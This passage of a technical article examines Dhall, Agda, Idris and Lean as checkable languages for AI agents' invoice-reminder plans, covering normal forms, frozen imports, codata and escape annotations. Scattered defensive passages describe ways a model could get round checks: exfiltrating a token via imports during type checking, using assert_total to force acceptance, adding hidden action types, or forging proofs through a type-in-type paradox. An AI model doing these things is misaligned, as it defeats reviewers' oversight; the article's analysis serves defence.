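        if overdue inv then [ Action.Remind inv.customer ] # rest else rest

let reminders =
      λ(invoices : List Invoice) →
        List/fold Invoice invoices (List Action) step ([] : List Action)

let plan =
      λ(invoices : List Invoice) →
          reminders invoices
        # [ Action.Report (List/length Action (reminders invoices)) ]

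let sample =
      [ { customer = "Ash",   status = Status.Open, late = True }
      , { customer = "Birch", status = Status.Paid, late = False }
      , { customer = "Cole",  status = Status.Open, late = True }
      ]

in  plan sample
```

Angle brackets enclose a union, a type whose values take one of several forms. An `Action` is either a reminder to a named customer or a report of a number. The operator `#` joins two lists. `merge` chooses a result according to the form of a union value and needs an entry for every form. It has no catch-all entry, so the lazy version of `overdue` that Agda accepted can't be written with `merge`. If someone adds a fourth billing status to the type, the plan fails the type check until its author adds an entry for that status.

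The program can be reduced by hand. `List/fold` replaces the list with nested calls of `step`, and the innermost call comes first here:

```
reminders sample
  = step Ash (step Birch (step Cole []))
  = step Ash (step Birch [Remind "Cole"])     Cole is open and late
  = step Ash [Remind "Cole"]                  Birch has paid
  = [Remind "Ash", Remind "Cole"]             Ash is open and late
```

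The length of this list is 2, so `plan` adds `Report 2` at the end. The interpreter prints the result like this:

```
[ < Remind : Text | Report : Natural >.Remind "Ash"
, < Remind : Text | Report : Natural >.Remind "Cole"
, < Remind : Text | Report : Natural >.Report 2
]
```

The fold, the test and all the names the author chose are gone. A name like `Action` is only an abbreviation in Dhall, so the full type appears in its place. A reviewer who can't program could read this list and notice that Birch isn't on it.

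Dhall was introduced in a 2016 post on the blog Haskell for All, which argued for reading normal forms in response to the objection that programmable configuration files become unreadable. Its example was a deliberately convoluted file of nested definitions that evaluates to a record with two fields. The post also noted that the type limits the shape of the result, however complicated the program is. For the invoice plan, the type `List Action` guarantees a finite list in which every entry is a reminder or a report.

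The model also wrote the definition of `Action`, and it could have added a third form that deletes a customer. Whoever runs the plan should therefore check it against a type defined in their own file, with an expression such as `./plan.dhall : ./permitted.dhall`. Dhall compares types by their structure, so a plan with an extra form of action would fail this check.

Unlike Agda, Dhall has no escape annotations. Haskell for All says that its type system has "no escape hatches". It is also much weaker for proofs. An author can add tests that the interpreter runs during type checking:

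```
let test =
      assert
        :   plan sample
          ≡ [ Action.Remind "Ash", Action.Remind "Cole", Action.Report 2 ]
```

This passes because both sides have the same normal form. A claim about all inputs usually fails, even when it is true. For example, Dhall's tutorial shows that the interpreter rejects the claim that n + n is even for every n, because it can't simplify the expression while n is unknown. So Dhall can test `plan` on sample lists, but it has no practical counterpart to the general proof that Agda accepts for `countRight`. The count is right in this plan only because the author computed it from the list of reminders.

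### Plans that need an answer first

The interpreter computes the whole list before the runner performs the first action, so the plan can't fetch the invoices and then decide whom to remind. An import could read the invoices from a file or a server, but the interpreter loads all imports before evaluation starts. It also reuses the first value of any repeated import, and the author has to write out each address in full because a program can't compute one. A plan therefore can't use imports to follow a server's page markers.

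Instead, the plan can take the answer as an argument. If the last line of the program is `in plan` rather than `in plan sample`, the result is a function from a list of invoices to a list of actions. The runner fetches the invoices and applies the function to get the list of actions. Dhall's Haskell library can load simple functions directly into a Haskell program, but not functions that take other functions as arguments. So the plan can receive a tool's result this way, but not the tool itself.

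Dhall can also evaluate a function before it has the argument. The tutorial's example takes a truth value `n` and returns four expressions:

```
λ(n : Bool) → [ n && True, n && False, n || True, n || False ]

normal form:

λ(n : Bool) → [ n, False, True, n ]
```

Two of the four results don't depend on the answer, and the normal form shows which ones.

For `plan`, the list of invoices is unknown, so the fold can't start. Its step appears in the normal form nearly as the author wrote it, with `overdue` filled in (the full types are abbreviated here):

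```
if    merge { Disputed = False, Open = inv.late, Paid = False } inv.status
then  [ Action.Remind inv.customer ] # rest
else  rest
```

A reviewer reading this plan's normal form can see both branches and can tell that disputed invoices never lead to a reminder, but can't see any customers' names. The normal form is also harder to read than the source because it repeats the whole fold. The fold appears twice because `plan` uses `reminders` for both the list and the count.

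It is more useful if the plan already knows most of the data. Suppose that the customers and statuses are fixed, and that the only open question is whether each invoice is late:

```
λ(ash : Bool) → λ(birch : Bool) → λ(cole : Bool) →
  reminders
    [ { customer = "Ash",   status = Status.Open, late = ash }
    , { customer = "Birch", status = Status.Paid, late = birch }
    , { customer = "Cole",  status = Status.Open, late = cole }
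    ]
```

The normal form is (again with `Action` for the full type):

```
λ(ash : Bool) → λ(birch : Bool) → λ(cole : Bool) →
  if    ash
  then    [ Action.Remind "Ash" ]
        # (if cole then [ Action.Remind "Cole" ] else [] : List Action)
  else  if cole then [ Action.Remind "Cole" ] else [] : List Action
```

Birch's name has disappeared, so Birch gets no reminder whatever the answers are. The test for Cole appears twice, once for each answer about Ash. With n open invoices, the normal form has 2ⁿ − 1 tests, which for 20 invoices is 1,048,575. This growth comes from the way `step` uses `rest` in both branches. The following version uses it once:

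```
(if overdue inv then [ Action.Remind inv.customer ] else [] : List Action) # rest
```

It produces the same reminders, and its normal form has only one test per open invoice. A model that writes plans for review would have to know this difference, because the type checker accepts both versions.

### Recursive types as functions

A plan that fetches data, decides and then fetches again needs a tree like the Agda `Plan`, where each command leads to further plans. The Agda type refers to itself, which Dhall doesn't allow, so Dhall programmers write such types as functions. Documentation on Hackage, the Haskell package archive, calls this the Church or Böhm-Berarducci encoding and compares it to the "visitor pattern" of object-oriented programming.

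A short example comes from a GitHub user, derrickturk (2021), in *Fun with Boehm-Berarduccin encoding, in Dhall, where you really need it*. A person has a name and a list of children, who are also persons:

```
let Person : Type =
      ∀(Person : Type) →
      ∀(MakePerson : { children : List Person, name : Text } → Person) →
        Person
```

The inner `Person` is a placeholder for any type the user of the data chooses, not the type being defined. `MakePerson` builds a value of that type from a name and a list of the children's results. A family is a function that takes both and applies `MakePerson` once for each person. To count the people, one chooses `Natural` as the type and, for `MakePerson`, a function that adds 1 to the sum of the children's numbers. A parent with two childless children gives 3. The recursion is already in the data, and every such family is finite, because someone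 had to write out each application of `MakePerson` or generate it with a fold.

The tree for the invoice plan works the same way, with one function for each kind of node:

```
let Plan =
      ∀(P : Type) →
      ∀(done : Natural → P) →
      ∀(fetch : (List Invoice → P) → P) →
      ∀(remind : Text → P → P) →
        P

let tree : Plan =
      λ(P : Type) →
      λ(done : Natural → P) →
      λ(fetch : (List Invoice → P) → P) →
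      λ(remind : Text → P → P) →
        fetch
          ( λ(invoices : List Invoice) →
              List/fold
                Invoice
                invoices
                (Natural → P)
                ( λ(inv : Invoice) →
                  λ(next : Natural → P) →
                  λ(count : Natural) →
                    if    overdue inv
                    then  remind inv.customer (next (count + 1))
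                    else  next count
                )
                done
                0
          )
```

The fold builds a function that takes the count so far and returns the rest of the plan. The fold starts from `done`, which ends the plan, and the 0 in the last line is the initial count. Now `fetch` is part of the plan, and a reviewer can see that it happens once, before any reminder.

A reviewer can also turn the tree back into a list for sample data, by choosing `List Action` as the type and supplying a test version of each command:

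```
tree
  (List Action)
  (λ(count : Natural) → [ Action.Report count ])
  (λ(next : List Invoice → List Action) → next sample)
  (λ(customer : Text) → λ(rest : List Action) → [ Action.Remind customer ] # rest)
```

This evaluates to the same three actions as before.

The paged variant needs a node that takes a marker and returns a page, and `Natural/fold` with a limit such as 500 to build the nested requests. The limit acts as fuel, so the author must decide what happens when it runs out. The fold's start value specifies what the plan does after page 500. The normal form of this plan has 500 nested copies of the same request, so a reviewer would do better to read the source.

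Loading the tree into the runner also needs care. Dhall's tutorial warns that the automatically generated Haskell decoder doesn't work for recursive types and, depending on the type, either throws an exception or never finishes. Dhall's guarantee covers evaluation only up to the normal form, so a runner that used this decoder could hang on a plan that had passed every check.

### A short source with a long normal form

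A plan without any unknown answers can also have an unreadable normal form:

```
Natural/fold
  20
  (List Action)
  (λ(actions : List Action) → actions # actions)
  [ Action.Remind "Ash" ]
```

Each round joins the list to itself, so the list has 2ⁿ entries after n rounds. After 20 rounds, Ash is due 1,048,576 reminders. Changing 20 to 50 leaves the source the same length but gives the list more than 10¹⁵ entries. Winitzki uses 50 rounds of doubling to turn a one-letter text into more than a petabyte of text.

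The type checker accepts both versions quickly, because it only has to confirm that the result is a `List Action`. Evaluation is guaranteed to end, but it may take impractically long, so whoever runs the plan still needs limits on time and memory. Dhall normally evaluates only what the result needs, so it doesn't build a huge list that nothing uses. But an `assert` about the list makes the interpreter compute it during type checking, so the limits have to cover type checking as well as evaluation.

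A reviewer who reads only the source of a plan this short might miss that it produces a million reminders, but the reminders would be obvious in the normal form. The reviewer also needs to see the number of actions, in case the display cuts off the list.

### Imports and frozen hashes

An organisation might keep its definition of `overdue` in a shared file that plans can import. Whoever controls the file can then change what a plan does after a reviewer has approved the plan. Winitzki gives an extreme example from Dhall's own tests, a one-line program that imports random text from a web service and has a different result on every run.

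Authors can prevent this by freezing the import, which means adding a hash:

```
let overdue = ./billing/overdue.dhall sha256:(64 hexadecimal digits)
```

Dhall computes the hash from the normal form of the imported expression. Before using the import, the interpreter recomputes the hash and rejects the program if it differs. Dhall's tutorial demonstrates this with three files. The first imports the second with a hash, and the second imports the third, which contains the number 1. If the third file changes to 2, the first fails, even though the second is unchanged. If the third changes to `if True then 1 else 2`, the first works again, because that expression's normal form is 1. Comments and spacing don't affect the hash either. A frozen definition can therefore be rewritten as long as its normal form stays the same.

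A frozen import of the invoices limits the approval to the data the reviewer saw. If a new invoice arrives between the review and the run, the plan fails instead of reminding someone who wasn't in that data. The command `dhall hash` also computes the fingerprint of a complete plan, so a runner could accept only plans whose fingerprints a reviewer has approved.

The hash doesn't show that the imported definition is good. The command `dhall freeze` adds hashes to whatever imports a file has, and a model could run it on an import it chose. A reviewer must either read the normal form, where the imported code replaces the import, or compare the hashes with a list the organisation keeps.

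Imports are also a risk before the review, because the interpreter has to load them to check the plan's type. They can read local files, environment variables and web addresses. A web import can send extra headers, and the tutorial shows a header that contains an access token from an environment variable. If a model could write such an import, it could send the token to an outside server while the plan was still being checked. The checker should run without network access or secrets in its environment. Agda's `--safe` option blocks system calls during type checking, but Dhall treats imports as an ordinary part of the language.

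### What a plan cannot inspect

Dhall programs can join texts, insert values into them and replace parts of them. They can't compare two texts or measure a text's length, and the operator `==` works only on truth values. Winitzki, whose book covers version 23.0.0 of the language standard, explains that the designers left these operations out to keep users from making a program's behaviour depend on analysing texts. Tests with `assert` can compare texts, but only if the texts are known during type checking.

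Because of these limits, the invoice plan can't skip a customer by name. It also can't interpret a status that the server sends as text, so the runner has to translate the status into one of the three forms. Dhall has types for dates and decimal numbers, but programs can do little with them except print them. `late` is therefore a truth value in the `Invoice` type, because the plan couldn't work it out from a due date. The plan could apply a minimum amount only if the amount were a whole number, for instance in cents.

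The restriction on texts also benefits agents, though Dhall's designers probably didn't have that in mind. Since no Dhall function can turn the content of a text into a decision, a message in the inbox can't change which actions a Dhall plan chooses. It can only end up inside a text that the plan passes on. The protection has a gap if the plan copies a recipient's address from a message. It disappears if the plan asks a language model to classify the message and then branches on the answer, because the message can mislead that model.

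The host program can extend the language. Dhall's tutorial shows how to add a function that compares natural numbers, and an organisation could add one for texts in the same way. Standard Dhall tools would then reject plans that use the function, because they don't include it. The new function would also be ordinary Haskell code, which Dhall doesn't check for termination.

### Maintenance and use

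Dhall's developers were still changing the language in late 2025, though slowly. The changelog of its Haskell implementation lists support for version 23.1.0 of the standard and, in release 1.42.3, a correction to a type-checking rule. In December 2025, the language standard's GitHub repository had 4,395 stars and had last been changed on 15 November. Dhall's README at that time still gave the ban on comparing texts as an example of the language's simplicity.

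The README and the tutorial both describe Dhall as a language for configuration files, and neither mentions an agent system that uses it for plans. Some project may have tried this without being mentioned there, but there is no documented case to compare with the invoice plan, and so no evidence on how reliably a language model can write plans in Dhall.

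## Agent loops that have no fixed end, in Idris and Agda

The daily variant of the invoice plan should run forever, so a checker that accepted only programs that finish would reject it. Most endless programs are mistakes, and the checker would be right to reject those. *Data and Codata*, a blog post by sigfpe, compares an idle operating system with a runaway loop. Both run forever, but the operating system still responds to its user, while the loop never produces anything. A total language can accept useful endless programs if its rules require them to keep producing output instead of requiring them to finish.

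### Codata and productivity

A list is data, which means that every value of the type is finite. Codata is a type whose values may be infinite. The usual example is a stream, a list without an end, which Idris defines like this:

```
data Stream : Type -> Type where
  (::) : a -> Inf (Stream a) -> Stream a
```

The constructor `::` builds a stream by joining one element to the rest of the stream. `Inf` marks the rest as possibly infinite, and Idris computes it only when another part of the program needs it.

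No program can finish computing an infinite stream, so the useful guarantee is productivity, meaning that the next element always arrives after finitely many steps. No compiler can decide productivity for every program, so Agda and Idris use a stricter rule, called guardedness, that they can check from the text of a definition. It allows a recursive call if the call is inside a constructor that produces output.

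Suppose the daily plan produces a stream with the number of reminders it sent each day. Here are two functions on that stream:

```
totals : Nat -> Stream Nat -> Stream Nat
totals soFar (n :: days) = (soFar + n) :: totals (soFar + n) days

busy : Stream Nat -> Stream Nat
busy (0 :: days) = busy days
busy (n :: days) = n :: busy days
```

`totals` keeps a running total of the reminders, so the counts 2, 0, 3 become 2, 2, 5. It passes the rule because it delivers a number before it calls itself. `busy` leaves out the days without reminders, and its first line fails the rule because it calls `busy` again without delivering anything. The rejection is justified, because if every customer paid on time from some day on, `busy` would search for the next number forever. One fix is to deliver a marker for each day without reminders.

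sigfpe describes guarded recursion as the mirror image of structural recursion, because a guarded function calls itself first and must then wrap the result in a constructor. For this to be safe, the language has to keep data and codata apart. Adding up all the elements is fine for a list, but never gives an answer for a stream.

The rule also rejects some productive definitions. Danielsson, in *Beating the Productivity Checker Using Embedded Languages*, gives this example, where `map suc` adds one to every element:

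```
nats = zero :: map suc nats
```

This is the stream 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each element depends only on the one before it. But `map` stands between the constructor and the recursive call, and the checker doesn't look at what `map` does. If `tail`, which drops the first element, stood there instead, the second element would be defined as itself and would never arrive. An author can avoid the problem with a function that takes the next number as an argument:

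```
from n = n :: from (suc n)
```

Danielsson's general solution is to define a small language in which `map` is a constructor, write the stream in that language, and add a guarded interpreter for it. This can be inefficient. With his interpreter, the number of additions needed to compute the nth Fibonacci number grows exponentially with n, while a direct definition in a lazy language needs only about n.

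### Total, covering and partial

Idris divides definitions into three categories. A `total` function handles every input, and it either finishes or keeps producing output. A `covering` function handles every input but may run forever without producing anything. A `partial` function may also leave some inputs unhandled.

According to Idris 2's *Theorem Proving*, a total function must pass checks on missing cases, recursion and self-referring types, and may call only total functions. One non-total function therefore makes all its callers non-total. For example, if a definition takes the first element of an empty list using a function with no case for empty lists, Idris reports that the definition is "not covering" and names the function responsible.

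The Idris documentation is inconsistent about the default. *Theorem Proving* says Idris allows all well-typed definitions, but a note there warns that not all of the passage applies to Idris 2 yet. Idris 2's *Types and Functions* says a function must be covering unless its author marks it `partial`. Anyone checking a plan can avoid relying on the default by using the line `%default total` or the compiler flag `--total`, which require every definition to be total unless its author explicitly marks it `covering` or `partial`.

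### The daily plan

The daily plan needs two types because each day's work should end but the sequence of days should not. `Plan` is the tree from the Agda version, with an added command that waits until the next day. `Invoice` and `overdue` are defined as before.

```
%default total

data Plan : Type -> Type where
  Done   : a -> Plan a
  Fetch  : (List Invoice -> Plan a) -> Plan a
  Remind : Invoice -> Plan a -> Plan a
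  Wait   : Plan a -> Plan a

data Process : Type where
  Round : Plan a -> (a -> Inf Process) -> Process

sendAll : Nat -> List Invoice -> Plan Nat
sendAll count []            = Wait (Done count)
sendAll count (inv :: rest) =
  if overdue inv
    then Remind inv (sendAll (count + 1) rest)
    else sendAll count rest

today : Plan Nat
today = Fetch (sendAll 0)

daily : Process
daily = Round today (\count => daily)
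```

`Plan` has no `Inf`, so every path through a day's plan reaches `Done`. `Process` uses `Inf` in `Round`. Idris accepts `daily` as total because `daily` refers to itself only inside `Round`, which delivers a complete plan for one day. The function `\count => daily` receives the day's count and ignores it, but another plan could use the count to choose what to do the next day.

In Agda, an author can describe an endless value by what it yields when someone inspects it:

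```
record Process : Set where
  coinductive
  field
    today : Plan Nat
    next  : Nat → Process
open Process

daily : Process
today daily       = invoicePlan
next  daily count = daily
```

These lines are copatterns. *Classical (Co)Recursion* (Downen and Ariola, 2021) explains them as the counterpart of pattern matching, with a line for each part of the output that a caller can ask for instead of a line for each form of the input. Agda requires the `--guardedness` option for this definition and permits that option in safe mode.

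### Running it with and without a limit

`daily` is only a description, so a runner has to carry it out. Its first part performs one day's plan:

```
perform : Plan a -> IO a
perform (Done x)        = pure x
perform (Fetch next)    = do invoices <- fetchInvoices
                             perform (next invoices)
perform (Remind inv p)  = do sendReminder inv
                             perform p
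perform (Wait p)        = do waitUntilTomorrow
                             perform p
```

The host program supplies the three functions that contact the outside world. `perform` can be total because each recursive call gets a smaller part of a finite plan.

The number of days still needs a limit, or the runner has to give up its claim to be total. The Idris 2 library has a type for fuel, with a constructor `Dry` for an empty supply and `More` for one unit on top of another supply:

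```
runFor : Fuel -> Process -> IO ()
runFor Dry         process          = pure ()
runFor (More fuel) (Round day next) = do
  count <- perform day
  runFor fuel (next count)

covering
run : Process -> IO ()
run (Round day next) = do
  count <- perform day
  run (next count)
```

`runFor (limit 30) daily` runs for thirty days and stops. Its fuel decreases every round, so Idris accepts `runFor` as total. `run` has no limit, and Idris would reject it without `covering`, because `next count` isn't a smaller part of anything finite and no constructor wraps the recursive call. Marking `run` as `covering` lets it compile, but then no function that calls it, including the main program, counts as total.

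Idris 2's *Data.Fuel* does the same thing another way. It defines an endless supply called `forever`, marks it `covering` and describes it as "fundamentally partial". With `runFor forever daily`, the host needs only one runner, and the only exception to totality is that one library value. An answer to the Computer Science Stack Exchange question *how to write a coterminating effectful program* calls this approach idiomatic. The answerer also agrees that `IO`, Idris's type for programs that act on the world, ought to be codata, in which case a runner like `run` could be total as well.

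### What the checker has certified

As in the Agda version, each day's plan issues finitely many commands and then returns a number. `daily` then produces the next day's plan in finitely many steps. So as long as the tool calls return and the runner keeps going, each day's plan finishes and the next one begins.

This doesn't determine how long a round takes or how many rounds there will be, since the runner decides the number. If a bug made `waitUntilTomorrow` return immediately, the process would send Ash one reminder after another, and every guarantee would still hold. Even without the bug, Ash gets a reminder every day until the invoice is paid, because the type doesn't limit how often the plan may write to the same customer.

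The place of `Inf` also matters. An Idris compiler test on Hackage uses a simpler type for endless programs, in which `Inf` follows every single command:

```
Do : Command a -> (a -> Inf (ConsoleIO b)) -> ConsoleIO b
```

A type like this guarantees only that another command will follow or the program will quit. The paged variant would pass, because each request for a page sits behind `Do`. With the faulty server that always returns the same marker, it would send reminders to the same customers forever while remaining productive. With `Process`, the paged plan can't be a single round, because its path might never reach `Done`. Idris would accept a plan that makes each page its own round, but the type would then guarantee only that the work on each page ends.

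Danielsson's stream processors, which read one stream and write another, use the same division. Only the write command is codata, so a processor can write forever but can read only finitely many elements in a row. Agda therefore rejects the processor `sink`, which reads forever and writes nothing. This restriction lets Agda accept the function that runs any processor, because output always comes eventually. `perform` is total for the same reason.

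### Describing the calls a function would make

`run` gives up totality because it performs an endless process. McBride's construction, in which a recursive call becomes a request, allows even a function that may never return an answer to be written as a total function. The first step is a type for these requests, shown here in Idris and slightly simplified:

```
data Calls : Type -> Type -> Type -> Type where
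  Answer : x -> Calls arg res x
  Call   : arg -> (res -> Calls arg res x) -> Calls arg res x
```

`Answer` holds a finished result. `Call` holds the argument of a recursive call and a function that takes the call's result and continues the computation. The type has the same shape as Hancock and Setzer's tree of commands, with recursive calls in place of tool calls.

The next step is to write the function so that it returns such a tree. Agda rejected the function that counts how often a batch of records can be halved, because the checker couldn't tell that half of a number is smaller. In the new form it looks like this:

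```
rounds : Nat -> Calls Nat Nat Nat
rounds Z     = Answer Z
rounds (S n) = Call (half (S n)) (\r => Answer (S r))
```

This `rounds` returns a description of the recursive call and what to do with its result. Because it doesn't make the call itself, the termination checker accepts it.

Something else has to make the calls. McBride defines a function that expands a tree by replacing every pending call with the tree for that call. For a batch of five records, it works as follows:

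```
rounds 5              Call 2, then add 1
after 1 expansion     Call 1, then add 2
after 2 expansions    Call 0, then add 3
after 3 expansions    Answer 3
```

Whoever runs the function chooses how to carry out the expansions. If the runner uses fuel, which McBride calls petrol, the minimum here is three units. Adding more can never turn an answer into a failure.

Another choice is to prove that the calls end. McBride derives from the tree a type whose values are evidence that the calls starting from a given argument are finite, a method that goes back to Ana Bove and Venanzio Capretta. The author has to supply this evidence for every argument to get an ordinary total function. For `rounds`, the evidence would again depend on a proof that halving makes a positive number smaller.

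The same method covers a Turing machine. The argument is the machine's current state and tape. If the state is halting, the function returns it. Otherwise, the function requests a call on the next state. For every machine, including one that never halts, this description is a tree with a single node.

### McBride's reply on Turing-completeness

McBride, who favours total languages, calls it a "false confession" to concede that they aren't Turing-complete, meaning able to express every possible computation. In any language, running a program takes more than evaluating an expression. If a total language counts as incomplete because an outside system has to keep the computation going, then the objection is about where to draw the line between a language and the system that runs it. In his view, total and partial languages can do the same things, and "the difference is in what you can promise".

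This is a convincing point about what people can write, but it doesn't remove Turing's limit. A function of type `Nat -> Nat` always returns a number, while one of type `Nat -> Calls Nat Nat Nat` is only guaranteed to return a tree. The definition `f s = Call s Answer`, which requests its own result, has the same type as `rounds`.

The main benefit for a plan is that its source no longer has to contain the limit. When Turner's fuel is an argument of the paged plan, the plan's author sets the 500-page limit. If the recursive call on the next marker is instead a request, like the plan's tool calls, whoever runs the plan sets the limit, much as agent frameworks cap the number of steps. They can then change it without another review of the plan.

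The person who runs the plan also has to set the limit and decide how to interpret a plan that reaches it without an answer. McBride's examples are pure calculations, so a runner can abandon or repeat them without harm. But if the paged plan stops after page 500, it has already sent reminders, and restarting from the first page would send them again.

### The delay type

Capretta proposed a type for computations that may never finish in 2005. Idris 2's *Control.Monad.Partial* includes a version of it:

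```
data Partial : Type -> Type where
  Now   : a -> Partial a
  Later : Inf (Partial a) -> Partial a
```

A value of this type is either a result available now or a step, `Later`, after which there is more to compute. The quiet-day marker that repaired `busy` does the same job. McBride translates his trees into this type by putting one `Later` before every recursive call.

The library contains a value `never`, a computation that never finishes, and lists it as total. A function that returns a `Partial` can therefore be total without ever producing an answer. To extract the answer, `runPartial` requires a proof that the computation ends. The author can write this proof separately from the program.

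A fuel limit that is sufficient for every part of a plan may be too small for the whole plan. McBride gives an example of two computations with one `Later` step each. Each finishes with one unit of fuel, but run in sequence they contain two `Later` steps, so one unit is not enough.

### Guarded recursion in Lean

The syntactic guardedness check rejects `nats` because `map` comes between the constructor and the recursive call. *Garlene* (Stepanenko, Bahr and Møgelberg, 2026) puts the guardedness requirement into the types instead, using guarded recursion. For every type A, the type ▸A contains values that become available one step later. In a recursive definition, the function's own name has a delayed type, so the body can use it only for output that comes at a later step.

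This system accepts `nats` because the first element is available immediately, and `nats` itself is available to `map` by the time the rest is needed. The rest of a stream has a delayed type, so the type checker rejects any definition that needs it immediately. Every definition that passes is productive, without a separate guardedness check.

Garlene is a small language inside Lean with its own logic. Stepanenko and colleagues proved in Lean that the logic is sound, so users can transfer their results into ordinary Lean developments. The language has only simple types, so it lacks types that depend on values, such as lists of a given length. According to the paper, no major proof assistant supports guarded recursion directly, and an extension of Agda that did is no longer maintained. The paper's two case studies are a version of the delay type and a mathematical model of a small programming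 language. An agent's plan with tool calls would be a new use for Garlene.

### Idris 2's escape annotations

An author can lower a definition's grade openly with `covering` or `partial`, and the lower grade then shows up in every caller. Other features of Idris 2 keep the grade and skip the check:

| In the source | Effect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `assert_smaller x y` | Returns `y` and tells the checker that it is smaller than `x` | An endless function counts as total |
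| `assert_total x` | Tells the checker to treat `x` as total | The same, and missing cases pass too |
| `believe_me x` | Gives `x` any type the author wants | The program can crash, or a false proof can pass |

The documentation uses `assert_smaller` for quicksort, where the claim is true, since the lists passed to the recursive calls really are shorter. Nothing stops an author from making a false claim:

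```
stuck : Nat -> Nat
stuck Z     = Z
stuck (S n) = stuck (assert_smaller (S n) (S n))
```

Idris has to accept the author's claim that `S n` is smaller than itself, so it counts `stuck` as total, although `stuck 1` never ends. `stuck` could also hang the compiler. According to Idris 2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the type checker evaluates only functions known to be total, to ensure that type checking ends, and `stuck` would be among them.

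The same page suggests `assert_total` for functions that Idris wrongly rejects. An agent that used it after every rejection would get its plans accepted without repairing them. The `--total` flag doesn't prevent this, so whoever accepts plans has to search the source for these three names. Idris 2's *Builtin* lists `believe_me` as total and describes its purpose as "Subvert the type checker".

Even in a plan without any of these annotations, the totality checker may accept functions that aren't total. *Theorem Proving* says this is because the checker's developers have put limited effort into it so far, and warns, "Do not rely on it for your proofs yet!"

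The other weakness is in Idris 2's logic. In a language where types are themselves values, every type has a type. Idris 2 currently has a single type called `Type`, which is its own type, though the developers say this will change. Until it does, an author can in principle construct a value of any type, including a proof of a false statement. The known constructions contain no recursive definition and no escape annotation, so searching the source for suspicious names won't find them. Agda arranges the types of types in an endless series of levels, so that none contains itself. Chan and Weirich explain that a system without such a hierarchy would be inconsistent. According to Agda's *Universe Levels*, an author has to turn on the option `--type-in-type` to get the same rule as Idris 2.

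A model is unlikely to write such a construction by accident while planning reminders, and the invoice plan doesn't need types of types. The gap matters more if the host asks for proofs with the plan, such as a proof that no reminder goes to a customer with a disputed invoice. A model that couldn't find a valid proof could adapt a published paradox, and Idris 2 would have no rule against it.

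## An ordinary agent script put through four checkers

Agents commonly write their scripts in Python, which checks little more than a program's syntax before running it. The following script surrounds the invoice plan with other things that agents do:

```python
# ask a language model for a letter until one is short enough
while True:
    letter = ask_model("Write a payment reminder")
    if len(letter) < 600:
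        break

# fetch every page of invoices
invoices, cursor = [], None
while True:
    page = fetch_page(cursor)
    invoices += page["items"]
    cursor = page.get("next")
    if cursor is None:
        break

# sort amounts by splitting the list
def quicksort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    pivot, rest = xs[0], xs[1:]
    return (quicksort([x for x in rest if x < pivot]) + [pivot]
            + quicksort([x for x in rest if x >= pivot]))

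# find every account linked to a debtor's account
def linked(links, start):
    todo, seen = [start], set()
    while todo:
        account = todo.pop()
        if account not in seen:
            seen.add(account)
            todo += links[account]
    return seen

# take the smallest amount, and look up an address
smallest = quicksort([inv["amount"] for inv in invoices])[0]
address = emails["Ash"]

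# add up a bill whose parts have parts of their own
def total(part):
    return part["amount"] + sum(map(total, part["parts"]))

# keep a retry function on the agent object itself
agent.retry = lambda me: me.retry(me) if server_down() else "ready"
agent.retry(agent)

# run code that the model has just written
exec(ask_model("Write Python that archives the paid invoices"))
```

To compare the four languages, we translate each part of the script as literally as the language allows. In languages without loops, a loop becomes a function that calls itself. Agda runs with `--safe` and Idris with `%default total`, without which Idris would accept most of the loops at its weaker `covering` grade. The Lean version may not use `partial`, `unsafe` (which switches off more checks than `partial` does) or `sorry` (which stands in for a missing proof).

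| Part of the script | Accepted as written | Why the others refuse | Usual rewriting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `while True` with a `break` | Lean | Nothing gets smaller from one round to the next | A limit on the rounds | A result for the case where the limit runs out |
| Pages until there is no cursor | Lean | The next cursor comes from the server | A page limit | A second kind of result, and later reminders |
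| Quicksort | None | The shorter lists are not parts of the input | A proof that they are shorter, or a library function | About ten lines in Lean |
| Graph search | Lean | The list of accounts to visit can grow | One round per account, or a two-part measure | Repeated work, or a longer proof |
| First item or missing key | Lean, with an added `!` | An empty list has no first item | A value that means "none" | A branch for every lookup |
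| Recursion through `map` | Lean | `map` receives the function without an argument | A second function for lists | A few lines per function |
| Function stored on its own object | None | The object's type refers to itself to the left of an arrow | Named handlers | A limit, and a central list of handlers |
| `exec` on new code | None | A total language can't contain its own evaluator | A tool call, a small command language or fuel | Weaker guarantees, or less freedom for the new code |

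### Loops that wait for an answer

The model may keep writing letters that are too long, and the script doesn't limit the number of attempts. In Agda and Idris, the loop becomes a function that calls itself without a smaller argument, so the termination checkers reject it. Dhall has no recursion. It also can't compute the length of a text, so the runner would have to test each letter and pass the result to the plan as true or false.

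Lean has `while` loops for code that performs actions, and it accepts this one without a proof that it ends. Lean's library defines the repetition, so the author doesn't have to write `partial`. A search for escape annotations in a Lean plan therefore has to include `while` and `repeat`. A tree type like `Plan` doesn't guarantee a finite tree either, because an author can use such a loop to build a tree that may have no end at run time.

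The usual rewrite limits the plan to, say, ten attempts. The author must then decide what the plan returns if all ten letters are too long. It could return the shortest one, a standard letter or nothing, and the checkers accept any of these.

### Paging with a limit

With paging, the result at the limit matters more, because the original plan sends reminders while it reads. If a faulty server keeps returning the page that lists Ash, a limit of 500 pages still lets the plan send Ash 500 reminders. The safer rewriting reads all the pages before it sends anything. This version is in Idris, with `Invoice` and `overdue` as before:

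```
%default total

record Page where
  constructor MkPage
  items : List Invoice
  next  : Maybe String

data Outcome : Type where
  Sent    : (count : Nat) -> Outcome
  Stopped : (cursor : Maybe String) -> (soFar : List Invoice) -> Outcome

data Plan : Type -> Type where
  Done      : a -> Plan a
  FetchPage : Maybe String -> (Page -> Plan a) -> Plan a
  Remind    : Invoice -> Plan a -> Plan a

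remindAll : Nat -> List Invoice -> Plan Outcome
remindAll count []            = Done (Sent count)
remindAll count (inv :: rest) =
  if overdue inv
    then Remind inv (remindAll (count + 1) rest)
    else remindAll count rest

paged : (pagesLeft : Nat) -> Maybe String -> List Invoice -> Plan Outcome
paged Z     cursor soFar = Done (Stopped cursor soFar)
paged (S k) cursor soFar =
  FetchPage cursor (\page =>
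    case page.next of
      Nothing => remindAll 0 (soFar ++ page.items)
      Just c  => paged k (Just c) (soFar ++ page.items))
```

`Maybe String` is either `Just` a cursor or `Nothing`. The recursive call passes `k`, which is one less than `S k`, so Idris accepts `paged` as total. Without the `pagesLeft` argument, Idris would reject the function for the same reason as Agda.

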